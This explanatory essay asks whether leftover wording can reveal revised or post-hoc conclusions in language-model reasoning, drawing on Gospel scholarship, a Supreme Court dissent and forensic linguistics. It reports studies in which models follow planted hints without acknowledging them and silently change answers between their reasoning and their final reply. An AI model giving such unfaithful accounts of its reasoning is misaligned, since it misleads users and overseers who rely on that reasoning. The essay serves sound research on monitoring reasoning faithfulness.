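# Detecting traces of revised conclusions in AI reasoning and outputs

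## What is a revised conclusion, and where could its traces lie?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Users read this reasoning to learn why a model answered as it did, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. Both groups assume that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but sometimes the answer was already fixed and the reasoning only justifies it. It might be possible to detect this by looking for wording that fits a different answer, as a manuscript scholar infers a lost draft from a sentence its author forgot to cut.

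A short memo shows what such wording looks like. It is a constructed example.

> Our library has one part-time technician and must choose between running its own catalogue server and paying for a hosted service. The question is mainly how to keep control of our costs and records. Running a server is easier than it sounds. The software is free, and the technician would need only three hours a week. Admittedly, someone must install the security updates by hand, but independence is worth that small inconvenience. The hosted service costs £4,000 a year. As shown above, the savings outweigh the inconvenience. We therefore recommend the hosted service.

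The memo's last sentence recommends the hosted service, but almost everything before it favors the server. The phrase "control of our costs and our records" frames the decision as a writer would if they planned to recommend the server. "Less daunting than it sounds" reassures staff about taking on a server, though nobody will have to under this recommendation. The writer admits a weakness of the server in the caveat about security updates, then excuses it. A writer planning to recommend the hosted service would have stressed that weakness and made concessions about the hosted service instead, but there are none. "Only three hours a week" makes the server sound like little work. "As shown above" refers to something missing from the memo, because the savings and the inconvenience described earlier both belong to the server.

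Each of these is a *leftover*, meaning wording, framing, tone, a number or a cross-reference that fits an abandoned conclusion and not the stated one. The most obvious explanation is that somebody wrote the memo in favour of the server, then changed the recommendation and left the rest alone. But a tired writer who meant "server" and typed "hosted service" in the last line would have produced the same memo without changing their mind.

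### Writing without an eraser

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a recursion. Call the user's input $S_0$ and the model $M$. At each step the model reads the whole sequence so far and returns one token, which joins the end:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

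The symbol $\oplus$ means "append". Only the tokens pass from one step to the next, so at each step the model must recompute its earlier internal results from them. (Real systems store some of these results to save time, but everything stored could be recomputed from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, do some sums mentally and add one word. Someone who reads the board sees the results but may not see the sums behind them.

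A model also cannot alter what it has already produced. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) treats this as a source of mistakes in its own right, because an early error becomes part of the input for everything that follows. People, by contrast, go back, insert and delete when they write, as Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser*. Boggia (2026) adds in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that a human writer shows readers only the clean result.

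Leftovers in human writing come from careless editing. A model writing in a single pass doesn't edit, so if its conclusion changes halfway, everything before that point stays as it was. The model can then admit the change ("wait, that is wrong"), which is an *announced revision*, or continue as though the earlier sentences had been leading to the new conclusion all along, which is an *unannounced revision*. If this account is right and unannounced revisions do happen, they should leave many leftovers in model text.

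Some experimental models can delete text they have already generated. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a passage at once over several rounds, and Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, trained one to replace, insert and delete tokens that it had already generated. It works in blocks, 32 tokens long in most of their tests, and edits the current block, so it probably can't revise a conclusion three paragraphs back. Diab's system writes with a cursor that can move and backspace. When it has just typed a word twice, it deletes the repeat with a probability of about 0.85, but it rarely catches a wrong word that looks plausible. Its final text can therefore show no trace of a revision, while the log of its actions keeps every deleted word. The models in everyday use can only append text, and the evidence on leftover traces is about those models.

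### The trace and the response

Reasoning models write in two stages. They first work through the problem in a *chain of thought*, or *reasoning trace*, enclosed between two special markers, and then write a *final response* for the user. The model produces both token by token, but training shapes them differently. Levy and colleagues note that developers optimise the response to present a solution to a reader, whereas the trace, in many training schemes, only has to help the model reach a good answer. The trace is under little pressure to be tidy, so it is the more promising place to look for abandoned conclusions.

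Outsiders often cannot read a model's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no readable reasoning by default. A summariser that keeps "the key ideas" may well drop a false start, and it may smooth over awkward phrasing that would have revealed an unannounced change. For these models, outsiders looking for traces of a revised conclusion mostly have to rely on the final response.

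### Four places where a conclusion can change

A model may replace one answer with another as early as when it processes the prompt, before it writes the first token of the trace. The replaced answer never appears in the text, so researchers have to infer it from the model's internal activations or from how the model answers when they alter the prompt.

When a model changes its conclusion within a reasoning trace, the old conclusion remains visible to anyone who has the raw text. Announced revisions are easy to spot there, but the announcement is weaker evidence of a revision than it looks. Levy and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else for the model and involve no reconsidering. Self-correction can also be a habit of style. Boggia counted the "not X, but Y" construction in short texts by three Claude models and found it in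 their speeches at about twice the human rate, 33.5 against 14.9 per ten thousand words. This shows that a model can produce the form of a correction when it has nothing to correct. However, the study is small, and its result would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It also covers only finished prose, so it doesn't show how many of the "waits" in a reasoning trace are only stylistic.

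Unannounced changes inside the trace seem to be rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) includes a search for "restoration errors", in which a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it in a later step or in the answer. The search found none, except in cases where the question was probably in the model's training data.

A model can also change its conclusion between the reasoning trace and the final response. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) induced such changes by planting a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four open models working on school mathematics problems and letting the models continue. In one case, the trace carried the error through to an answer of 20 dollars without correcting it, but the final response gave the correct answer, 18 dollars. With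 three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, this happened in 55 to 78 percent of the altered problems. Without planted errors, a wrong trace was followed by a right answer in 1.9 percent of cases for one model on one test set and in less than one percent everywhere else, so these silent changes are rare in ordinary use on this kind of problem. Anyone who can read the trace can find the abandoned conclusion, but a user who sees only "18 dollars" has no sign that the conclusion changed.

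The last place is between drafts or conversation turns, when a user asks for a change and the model rewrites a document. These rewrites often leave traces of the old version. Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, gave language models synthetic scientific papers along with an instruction to change one fact, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. In that example, models reliably changed the number wherever it appeared, and usually the standard label "medium-scale" as well. They did much worse with looser descriptions that had depended on the old number, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling" or "a few hundred items". On these harder sentences, the best of five systems made about 70 percent of the necessary updates and the worst about 15 percent. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, studied plans, invoices and schedules that a model and a user had built up over a conversation,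 and likewise found that most errors were missed updates rather than needless changes. A reader who doesn't have the earlier draft to compare must infer what it said, and these results suggest looking for clues in vague descriptions rather than in numbers or standard labels.

In both studies, the experimenters requested a revision and counted the traces it left. The results show that revision can leave traces, but not how often an apparent trace in ordinary output comes from a revision. In both cases, the model revised its answer because the user changed a fact, not because it reached a different conclusion on its own.

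### Faithful reasoning, post-hoc reasoning and the hint test

Reasoning is *faithful* when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer, even if that answer is wrong. Reasoning is *post-hoc* when the model wrote it to support an answer that was already fixed. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such an answer *pre-committed* and place the commitment before the trace begins, where they can often detect it from the model's activations. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use a slightly later cutoff and include answers that the model reaches early in its trace and then reasons back from. An answer fixed before the first token has no earlier conclusion visible in the trace, but one fixed in the third sentence may have replaced a conclusion that the first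 two sentences were heading towards.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, warns against conflating post-hoc reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, as people tend to do. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model might multiply two small numbers internally and then write down the steps it used, in which case its account is faithful even though the answer came first. The paper argues that post-hoc reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful because the answer does not depend on what the reasoning contains.

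The standard experiment on faithfulness is the *hint test*. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question and picks A. The researchers then ask the same question again, but first tell the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model now picks B, the hint has presumably changed its answer. If it argues for B without mentioning the professor, the researchers score its reasoning as unfaithful. They exclude questions on which the model does not switch.

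Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) show in *Catching rationalization in the act* why the second question is indispensable. A model that picks B after a hint towards B may be following the hint, which they call "motivated", or it may have been going to pick B anyway, which they call "aligned". The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the trace alone. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the model answers without the hint.

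Models often fail the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it mattered, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young repeated the experiment on twelve open models and got rates from about 40 to 90 percent. A keyword count in the same study found an acknowledgement in roughly 87 percent of the traces but only 29 percent of the answer texts.

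Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace may fail to mention a hint merely because explanations always leave things out. They sampled the same hinted questions repeatedly. For one model, the chance of getting at least one trace that mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9 within sixteen attempts. For the two other models it stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. Incompleteness therefore explains some of the failures but leaves many unexplained.

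The hint test shows that an answer depended on the hint, but not when the model settled on that answer, which matters when looking for leftovers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) took traces that had followed a hint without mentioning it, cut them off after each sentence, and gave the opening portions to the same model without the hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer, and the rise was mostly gradual. The paper interprets this as "nudged reasoning", in which small biased choices add up. If so, the trace is unfaithful but not post-hoc, because the reasoning did lead the model to its answer. The evidence is not conclusive, since a skilful argument for an answer fixed in advance might also persuade a model that never saw the hint. The word "Wait" also appeared 30 percent less often in hinted traces, so the hint did not fill the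 reasoning with visible changes of mind.

### From leftover to revision, and from revision to rationalisation

Treating a leftover sentence as proof of post-hoc reasoning requires two separate inferences, and either can fail while the other holds. The first is that because the sentence fits another conclusion, the text once had another conclusion. The second is that because the conclusion changed, the model wrote the stated reasons to fit an answer it already had.

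In the library example, a model might have written the memo in one pass, favouring the server at first. It then calculates for the first time that three hours a week is 156 hours a year, which at £30 an hour comes to £4,680, more than the hosted service costs. It switches its recommendation, but the earlier sentences stay because it cannot remove them. If it did the sum in the trace or internally, the memo shows the switch but not the reason for it. A reader would be right to infer a revision but wrong to infer rationalisation, because the model changed its answer for a good reason, and honest reconsideration should be expected to leave traces of the earlier view in the text.

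Now suppose the prompt mentioned that the director likes the hosted service, and this fixed the model's conclusion before it wrote the first token. The model frames the decision around scarce staff time from the opening line, stresses security updates and ends by recommending the hosted service. Every sentence fits the recommendation because the model never had a different conclusion. All the reasoning is post-hoc, yet the memo contains no leftovers, so a text without them is not evidence of honest reasoning.

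Both inferences are correct in a narrower case. The model drafts the memo in favour of the server, the user then mentions the director's preference, and the model changes its recommendation and gives new reasons, leaving some of the old wording in place. Here the stated reasons did come after the answer. We know this from the user's message, because the leftover wording looks the same as that left by the model that did its sums. The wording's value as evidence depends on how often each kind of history produces it.

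No published study appears to have tested both inferences together. Kruthof and Kikuta start with a known revision and count the traces it leaves. Researchers who run hint tests start with a known influence on the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Someone reading a suspicious memo has to work backward from the traces to an unrecorded history.

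## How do textual scholars and court watchers infer an earlier version from its leftovers?

Biblical scholars have long worked backward in this way with three of the four Gospels. Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories in the same order and often in the same words, so some of the writers must have worked from another's text. Scholars call the question of which Gospel drew on which the *synoptic problem*. Most of them think that Mark was written first and that Matthew and Luke each drew directly on it.

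Goodacre (1998), in *Fatigue in the Synoptics*, complained that many people believed this but few could give a good reason for it. His own reason depends on leftovers. Michael Goulder had argued in 1974 that a writer who adapts an older text changes it freely at the start of a story and follows it more closely later on, a habit he called "fatigue". If an early change requires later changes that the writer doesn't make, the old wording stays in a story it no longer fits. Goodacre compares the results to continuity errors in films and argues that they reveal which text the writer was copying.

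### Herod's grief and the deserted city

One of his examples is the death of John the Baptist. In Mark's version, Herod Antipas is a "king" throughout. Herod's wife Herodias wants John dead, but Herod protects him, considers him righteous and likes listening to him. It therefore makes sense that Herod grieves when he is asked for John's head.

Matthew opens the same story by calling Herod "the tetrarch", the correct title for a minor ruler who depended on Rome. Eight verses later he calls him "the king", as Mark does. Matthew also changes the plot so that Herod himself wants John dead, yet the king still grieves when the request comes.

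In Goodacre's reconstruction, Matthew worked from Mark's text, correcting Herod's title and shortening the story by dropping Herodias's grudge and Herod's liking for John. Later in the story he went back to following Mark and copied Herod's grief, although he had removed the reason for it.

The slip over Herod's title is the weaker evidence of the two. Akin, in *Editorial Fatigue and the Synoptic Problem*, points out that people at the time used "king" loosely. In John's Gospel the chief priests say they have no king but Caesar, although the Romans were proud that the Caesars were not kings. Matthew may have given the exact title once and then used the common one. Herod's grief is harder to explain because it is part of the plot. Mark gives Herod a plain reason to grieve, whereas Matthew's readers have to infer one. Matthew does say that Herod feared the people, who thought John a prophet,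 so Herod may have wanted John dead and still regretted having to kill him at a dangerous moment.

Goodacre considers Luke's version of the feeding of the five thousand the best example. In Mark, a crowd follows Jesus and the disciples to a deserted place, and when it gets late, the disciples want to send people to the surrounding villages to buy food. Luke moves the scene to "a city called Bethsaida", but the disciples still say "we are here in a desert place" and want to send the crowd to the villages for food and lodging. People in a city could find both nearby, so the late hour no longer matters and there is no reason for the miracle.

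This contradiction is more obvious than Herod's grief, but it is weaker evidence of which text Luke was using. Matthew's version also takes place in a deserted spot, as Goodacre concedes in a footnote, so Luke would have made the same slip working from Matthew. The example suggests that Luke relied on an older account with a deserted setting, but not whose account it was. The text of Luke is also uncertain. Some manuscripts have "village" or "a desert place" where others have "city", and Goodacre takes this as a sign that ancient copyists noticed the problem too. One modern commentator suggests that the group was further along the shore from Bethsaida.

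### What gives the argument a direction

If two versions of a story survive and only one contradicts itself, you can't tell from the contradiction alone which version came first. The later writer may have introduced the contradiction or removed it.

Goodacre therefore looks at where in the passage the changes fall. In five of his six main examples, Matthew or Luke departs from Mark at the beginning, in wording typical of his own style, and agrees with Mark later on, in wording less typical of him. For example, Matthew opens the healing of a leper with "many crowds", a phrase he uses five times and Mark never uses. Jesus then heals the man and orders him to tell no one, which is pointless if crowds were watching. In Mark, the leper meets Jesus privately, so the order makes sense. The order is also typical of Mark, who often returns to the theme of secrecy, while Matthew shows little interest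 in it elsewhere.

The feeding of the five thousand is the only example without a typical opening. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why Luke would move the story to Bethsaida, so the example Goodacre calls his best does not meet his own strictest test.

Goodacre also admits that the argument is partly circular. Scholars decide what is typical of Matthew partly by where he differs from Mark, which already assumes that Matthew was editing Mark. Goodacre replies that scholars have other ways to judge what is typical. A word count of the whole Gospel, like the one for "many crowds", is one of them, because it needs no assumption about who copied whom.

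The argument also depends on there being no cases that point the other way. Mark's Gospel has many clumsy and inconsistent passages, but Goodacre finds none in which Mark starts in his own manner and then drifts into Matthew's or Luke's wording.

All of this requires having Mark's text. Goodacre's treatment of a parable about money shows how much harder the inference is when the possible source is lost. In Luke's version, a nobleman gives one pound each to ten servants. When he returns, Luke describes the first servant, the second and then "the other", as though there were only three. The nobleman takes the last servant's pound and gives it to the man "who has the ten pounds", but by Luke's own account that man has eleven and has just received ten cities. A reader who had only Luke could guess that an earlier version had three servants and no cities. Matthew's version does have three servants,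 and the first has exactly ten talents.

But Luke may have changed a version other than Matthew's. Mark doesn't have this parable, and most scholars think that Matthew and Luke both took such material from a lost collection known as *Q*. If the parable in Q had three servants, Luke could have drifted back to Q. Scholars can use the leftovers to guess what the earlier version contained, but not to identify the document. The same limit applies to a reader who has only the final text of the library memo.

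### Three objections

Goodacre had no text of Q to compare with Matthew, so he argued from silence. Matthew often lapses into Mark's wording, so if he had also been copying Q, he should sometimes have lapsed into Q's. Goodacre looked for cases and found none. He concluded that Q probably never existed and that Luke had used Matthew.

*Editorial Fatigue and the Existence of Q* (2019), a reply in the journal *New Testament Studies*, rejects this argument. It questions whether Matthew would have treated Q as he treated Mark, or as Luke treated Q, and disputes the claim that Matthew shows no fatigue in this material. Its conclusion concerns only Q and leaves open whether fatigue shows that Mark wrote first.

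John the Baptist calls his listeners a "brood of vipers" in a sermon that appears in both Matthew and Luke. Goodacre wrote in an email, reported in a footnote to the reply, that the insult suits the audience in Matthew much better than the audience in Luke. The reply grants that the phrase is more typical of Matthew but objects that a reader who had only Luke would find nothing odd there.

Another weakness is the small number of cases. Akin counts only two examples of Luke's fatigue in the material that Matthew and Luke share but Mark lacks, and remarks that if Luke has two, Matthew might easily have none. A rough calculation supports this. If slips were rare and independent, and Matthew made them at the same rate as Luke, an expected count of two would leave him with none about one time in seven. But Goodacre's 1998 article lists five examples in Luke, some of them minor. With an expected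 count of five, Matthew would have none less than one time in a hundred. The strength of the argument from silence therefore depends on whether one accepts the minor cases.

Other critics argue that the evidence for Mark's priority fits the opposite order equally well. *Griesbach Rethought* (Dufvevind, 2021) defends the old theory that Mark wrote last and combined Matthew and Luke. If Mark could merge his two sources phrase by phrase, perhaps with wax tablets for notes, then the coherent version may be the late one, and no editor lapsed into a source's wording. Akin adds that the most glaring contradictions are, paradoxically, poor evidence that the coherent text came first, because a later editor would notice and repair them in his source. Minor contradictions would slip past an editor and are better evidence of direction, but it is less certain that they are leftovers at all.

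Goodacre answers with the pattern described above, in which the typical wording comes first and the borrowed wording later. He says no cases run the other way and challenges his opponents to produce some. Akin accepts that dozens of cases all pointing in one direction would be persuasive, because no editor would catch every one of them, but Goodacre's article has only six main cases.

If Mark wrote last and tidied up the story, that explains why his version is coherent, but not why Matthew, writing without Mark, gave Herod a grief that contradicts his own wishes. Someone who believes that Mark wrote last could answer that Matthew was adapting a different source, perhaps a spoken one. The grief would then still be left over from an earlier version, and the only mistake would be identifying that version with Mark's Gospel. Reversibility therefore weakens the claim about which document came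 first much more than the claim that Matthew was adapting something.

Akin's third complaint is that the word "fatigue" assumes a state of mind that nobody can observe. His best example is the scene in which Jesus' family arrives and stands "outside". Mark has said that Jesus was in a house, but Matthew has not. Matthew uses "outside" within eight Greek words of introducing the scene, just as he returns to Mark's text after using other material, so he is unlikely to have tired by then. Akin thinks Matthew may have shortened the story on purpose and trusted readers to imagine a house. He prefers the terms "editorial reversion" or "inconsistent redaction".

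Goodacre makes a claim about the writer's mind when he calls these slips unconscious mistakes. His evidence in the case of the house is that Matthew soon afterwards has Jesus leave "the house", as if he had already mentioned one. This shows that Matthew was picturing a house, but he could have been doing so while shortening the story deliberately. Akin's complaint about the name therefore seems right, but it barely weakens the inference, because even a deliberate abridger who leaves "outside" in place is working from a text that placed Jesus indoors. Whether the slip was unconscious matters only if the writer might have kept the misfit for its effect.

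### A change of vote at the Supreme Court

Lawyers drew the same kind of inference from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the case over President Obama's health care law. Insiders later talked to reporters, so we can compare the clues with an account of what happened.

The law required most Americans to buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Chief Justice John Roberts and the four other conservative justices believed that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover this requirement. But Roberts upheld it as a tax, and the four liberal justices gave him a majority. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the liberals' main opinion, which agreed with Roberts on the result but not on the commerce power. The other four conservatives published an unsigned joint dissent.

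Some readers suspected almost at once that this dissent had started out as the opinion of the Court. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was the Dissent Originally a Majority Opinion?* raised the possibility after a quick first reading. The law professor Paul Campos made the fullest case, in Salon's *Did John Roberts switch his vote?*

Campos's first clue was that the four dissenters call Ginsburg's opinion a dissent, by his count at least fifteen times within a few pages. Justices in the majority normally use that word for the losing side, but Ginsburg had won. An obvious explanation is that the four wrote those pages when they expected to win and never updated them.

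The innocent explanation is that Ginsburg did dissent on part of the case. Her opinion's formal label, which Minow cites in full in *Affordable Convergence*, includes the words "dissenting in part". Blackman (2012), in *So what happened in NFIB v. Sebelius?*, noticed that the four joint dissenters use the word "dissent" when discussing her view of the commerce power, which had only four votes. The Volokh Conspiracy added an update accepting that she had technically dissented, but still found it odd to call a winner's opinion "the dissent". The wording is slightly odd, but the four could have used it even if Roberts had held his final view from the start.

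Campos also pointed to the word "we". The dissenters write like a court announcing a ruling. KFF Health News' *Court’s Dissenters Argue That ‘Entire Statute Is Inoperative’* quotes a typical sentence from their opening: "We conclude that they do". But four people writing together would naturally say "we" whether they had won or lost.

One use of "we" is much harder to explain. On page 35 of her published opinion, Ginsburg complains that "THE CHIEF JUSTICE" has failed to explain why the insurance requirement threatens the constitutional order. The four dissenters quote this complaint, but they write "The dissent claims that we" have failed to explain it, and reply, "But we have done so." Her published opinion accuses Roberts, not them. Campos infers that her draft criticised an opinion of the Court that all five conservatives supported, and that she redirected the criticism at Roberts after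 he withdrew his support, while the four kept their reply unchanged.

This is the best of the clues because two separate groups had to keep two documents consistent, and the documents no longer match. It isn't conclusive, because the four agreed with Roberts about commerce and may have taken a criticism of his argument as a criticism of their own. Even if they did, they misdescribed what she had written.

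Campos found another clue in the section on taxes. The dissenters say that treating the penalty as a tax would raise a difficult constitutional question, and add that "we have no need to address the point". In Campos's view, only a Court that had rejected the tax argument could say this. But the four dissenters had rejected that argument themselves, so the sentence would suit a dissent as well as a majority opinion.

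A clue from Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the four, is even weaker. His short separate dissent in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (Thomas, 2012) calls the four's text "our joint opinion" and, in the next sentence, "the joint dissent". Mother Jones' *Was the Obamacare Dissent Originally the Majority Opinion?* (2012) conceded that the first phrase might just be a typo. It may not even be a typo, since a dissent is also an opinion.

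Finally, the dissenters barely engage with Roberts. Phillips and Hales, in *Postmortem on NFIB v. Sebelius*, call it remarkable that the four never mention his opinion, even though they agree with parts of it and answer Ginsburg. But Campos, in Salon's *Roberts wrote both Obamacare opinions* (2012), says that the first 46 pages never mention Roberts's opinion and the last 19 mention it repeatedly. The dissenters certainly knew the outcome when they finished, because they complain that "our judgment today has disregarded" a basic truth about liberty. If Campos is right about the pages, the break after page 46 could separate an old draft from a later addition, or the work of different authors.

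### What the reporting confirmed

Three days after the ruling, Jan Crawford reported in CBS News' *Roberts switched views to uphold health care law* that two sources had confirmed that Roberts changed his vote. By their account, he first sided with the conservatives and assigned himself the majority opinion. He began to waver in May, circulated an opinion upholding the law in early June, and then resisted a month of efforts to win him back.

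The same sources denied that the dissent had begun as Roberts's opinion. They said the four wrote it themselves in June, dividing up the parts, with Justices Anthony Kennedy and Antonin Scalia doing most of the work. They described the silence about Roberts as a deliberate signal that the four no longer wanted to argue with him. A week later, in CBS News' *Discord at Supreme Court is deep, and personal*, Crawford added that the four had written the dissent to look like a majority decision because they hoped Roberts would rejoin them.

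Campos's own source said it was flatly untrue that the dissent was written from scratch in June. According to this person, Roberts's chambers drafted most of the dissent's first three quarters in April and May. Talking Points Memo's *Very Interesting* reported that one of its journalists had reached a similar view by close reading alone. The insiders are all anonymous, and the two accounts of who wrote the text cannot both be true.

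The majority-style wording is left over from a draft if Campos's source is right, but if Crawford's sources are right, the four were imitating the opinion they hoped to publish and the wording is not a leftover. Roberts changes his vote in both accounts. The clues fit both, so they cannot show who wrote the text, though the journalist at Talking Points Memo had tried to use them for that.

Campos was right about the vote, but not all of his clues were sound. The word "dissent" would have been accurate anyway. He also used it to argue that Roberts must have switched at the last possible moment, after the others had approved their text for the printer, but Crawford's sources put Roberts's new opinion several weeks earlier. Both Campos and The Volokh Conspiracy mention rumours before the ruling that Roberts was under pressure to uphold the law. The readers who spotted the clues therefore already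 had reason to suspect a change of vote, and people with that suspicion will find signs of one in wording that others would pass over.

Campos argued that the four dissenters must have left the references in place deliberately, to expose Roberts, because their sixteen clerks had proofread every word and knew how to use search-and-replace. If he was right, the references were evidence of a real change of vote, but they survived only because the dissenters wanted readers to know about it. Anyone who reasons from leftovers has to consider whether the writer had a motive to leave them.

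Roberts's own opinion also contains a possible leftover, a long argument that the commerce power cannot support the insurance requirement. That argument suits a decision to strike the requirement down, but Roberts upheld it as a tax, so Phillips and Hales call the discussion completely unnecessary. He may have kept it from an earlier draft. But a passage that suits an abandoned conclusion can still have a use in the new version. Crawford suggests that this one did, because it limits what Congress can do in future cases and some of its phrases seem designed to attract Kennedy's vote.

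None of this shows why Roberts changed his mind. Crawford reports that a conservative justice asked Roberts to explain and was not satisfied with the answer. Justices first vote right after the oral argument, and WGBH's *Did Roberts Flip on the Health Care Decision* (2012) notes that they quite often change their views as drafts circulate. Minow finds it odd that people treated the change as a scandal, since a judge who changes position during a case is at least as likely to be open to reason as to be yielding to politics. Insiders confirmed that court watchers were right to infer a revision from the wording, but only suspicion supports the further inference that Roberts was rationalising.

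### Derek Bentley's statement

When no earlier version survives and no insider has described one, an investigator can still check how often a suspicious feature appears in ordinary writing. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard did this with Derek Bentley's police statement.

In November 1952, Bentley, who was nineteen, and Christopher Craig, who was sixteen, tried to break into a warehouse in Croydon. Craig shot a policeman dead after another officer had caught hold of Bentley. Craig was too young for the death penalty, but Bentley was hanged in January 1953. The evidence against him included a statement that the police swore he had dictated without any questions from them. Bentley said that the officers had asked questions and worked his answers into the text, which would mean that the missing earlier version was a conversation.

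Some of Coulthard's evidence consisted of denials that seem to answer a question. Bentley's account of climbing to the roof includes the sentence "Up to then Chris had not said anything." People telling a story rarely mention that nothing was said unless somebody has asked. Like the dissenters' reply to Ginsburg, the sentence responds to something the reader cannot see.

Coulthard also noticed how often Bentley's statement uses the word "then". It occurs ten times in 582 words, or about once every 58 words, often after the subject, as in "Chris then" and "I then". To find out whether this was unusual, he collected some statements by ordinary witnesses and some by police officers. The witnesses used "then" once in about 930 words, while the officers used it 29 times in about 2,270 words, or once every 78. He also checked a large corpus of spoken English for the phrase "I then", which occurs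 three times in Bentley's statement, and found it about once every 165,000 words.

The witness sample is tiny, and one occurrence is too few to establish a rate. The spoken corpus is far larger, and it is a fair comparison because the police claimed to have written down Bentley's speech word for word. The figures make it very likely that a police officer shaped the phrasing. They don't show that anyone asked questions, since an officer taking dictation might have changed "then I" to "I then" out of habit. Coulthard had to rely on the denials to infer questioning, and he had no comparable count for those.

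The Court of Appeal quashed Bentley's conviction in 1998, chiefly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. As with Roberts's vote, the outcome favours those who had doubted the text but does not test their method.

### When the inference works

A leftover is evidence of an earlier version only to the extent that its wording would be unlikely without one. Goodacre can judge this because he has Mark's text, and Coulthard could judge it for "then" because he had counts from other speakers and writers. For a language model, the earlier version might be a previous draft or the raw reasoning trace, and other answers to the same question could serve as a substitute. Counts of a feature should come from the same model's ordinary writing. The heavy use of "not X, but Y" that Boggia measured in Claude models shows how misleading a human baseline could be.

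The wording also has to depend on the old version. Herod's grief makes sense only with an explanation that Matthew has removed, and the reply to Ginsburg makes sense only with an accusation that is missing from her published text. "King" and "dissent" don't depend on an earlier version, because each has an ordinary meaning that fits the current text. People assessing such evidence should decide what counts as a misfit before they learn which conclusion the writer supposedly abandoned. The readers of the health care opinions had already heard the rumours, and both sides in the argument over Q had a theory to defend.

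Testing the method on texts with a known history would show how well it performs. When Goodacre restated his argument on the blog of the historian Bart Ehrman, one reader asked whether anyone had calibrated the method on known cases of copying. Such a test would need unrevised texts as well as revised ones, to measure how often the method detects revision where there was none. This is easier with language models than with ancient manuscripts, because an experimenter can generate both kinds of text in any quantity.

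It is also easier to tell which conclusion came first in a model's output. Goodacre has to argue about which text is older, but a model that writes in a single pass produces its sentences in the order they appear. If the opening favours the server and the ending recommends the hosted service, the opening is older. The Gospel examples have the opposite layout, with new material at the start and the old wording returning further down. A model asked to rewrite a document, however, is in Matthew's position, because it has the old text in front of it and produces a new one from the top. If it behaves as Goulder thought Matthew did, the leftovers should cluster towards the end of the rewrite, where they would be easy to count.

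## When does a language model settle on its answer?

The order of a model's sentences doesn't show when it settled on its answer. The timing matters because, as with the library memo, the text can contain traces of an abandoned answer only if the model changed its answer after it started writing.

Researchers can study when a model settles on its answer without relying on the wording of its reasoning. They can look for the answer in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, or they can stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer immediately. Results from both methods suggest that the timing depends heavily on the question. Models often settle on easy answers before they start reasoning, but they usually reach answers that need several steps while reasoning.

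### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested five small models, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the model's activations at the colon, before it had written any reasoning. Then they let it reason and answer.

To find the answer in those numbers they built a *probe*, a simple classifier that works on activations. Theirs needs only two averages. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations that came before a "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

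$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ points from the typical "no" towards the typical "yes". For a new question with activations $\mathbf{x}$, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and a higher score predicts "yes". The order of the options A and B varied at random, so the probe could not succeed by learning a letter.

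Cox and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models, and how many percentage points reasoning added to their accuracy on average.

| Task | Example | AUROC before reasoning | Average gain from reasoning |
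|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | Does an iPhone belong at the battle of Iwo Jima? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | Given clues about three books, is the black one leftmost? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

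The probe predicts the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B got about a fifth of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning, yet the probe separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers with an AUROC of 0.996. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not have scored so high.

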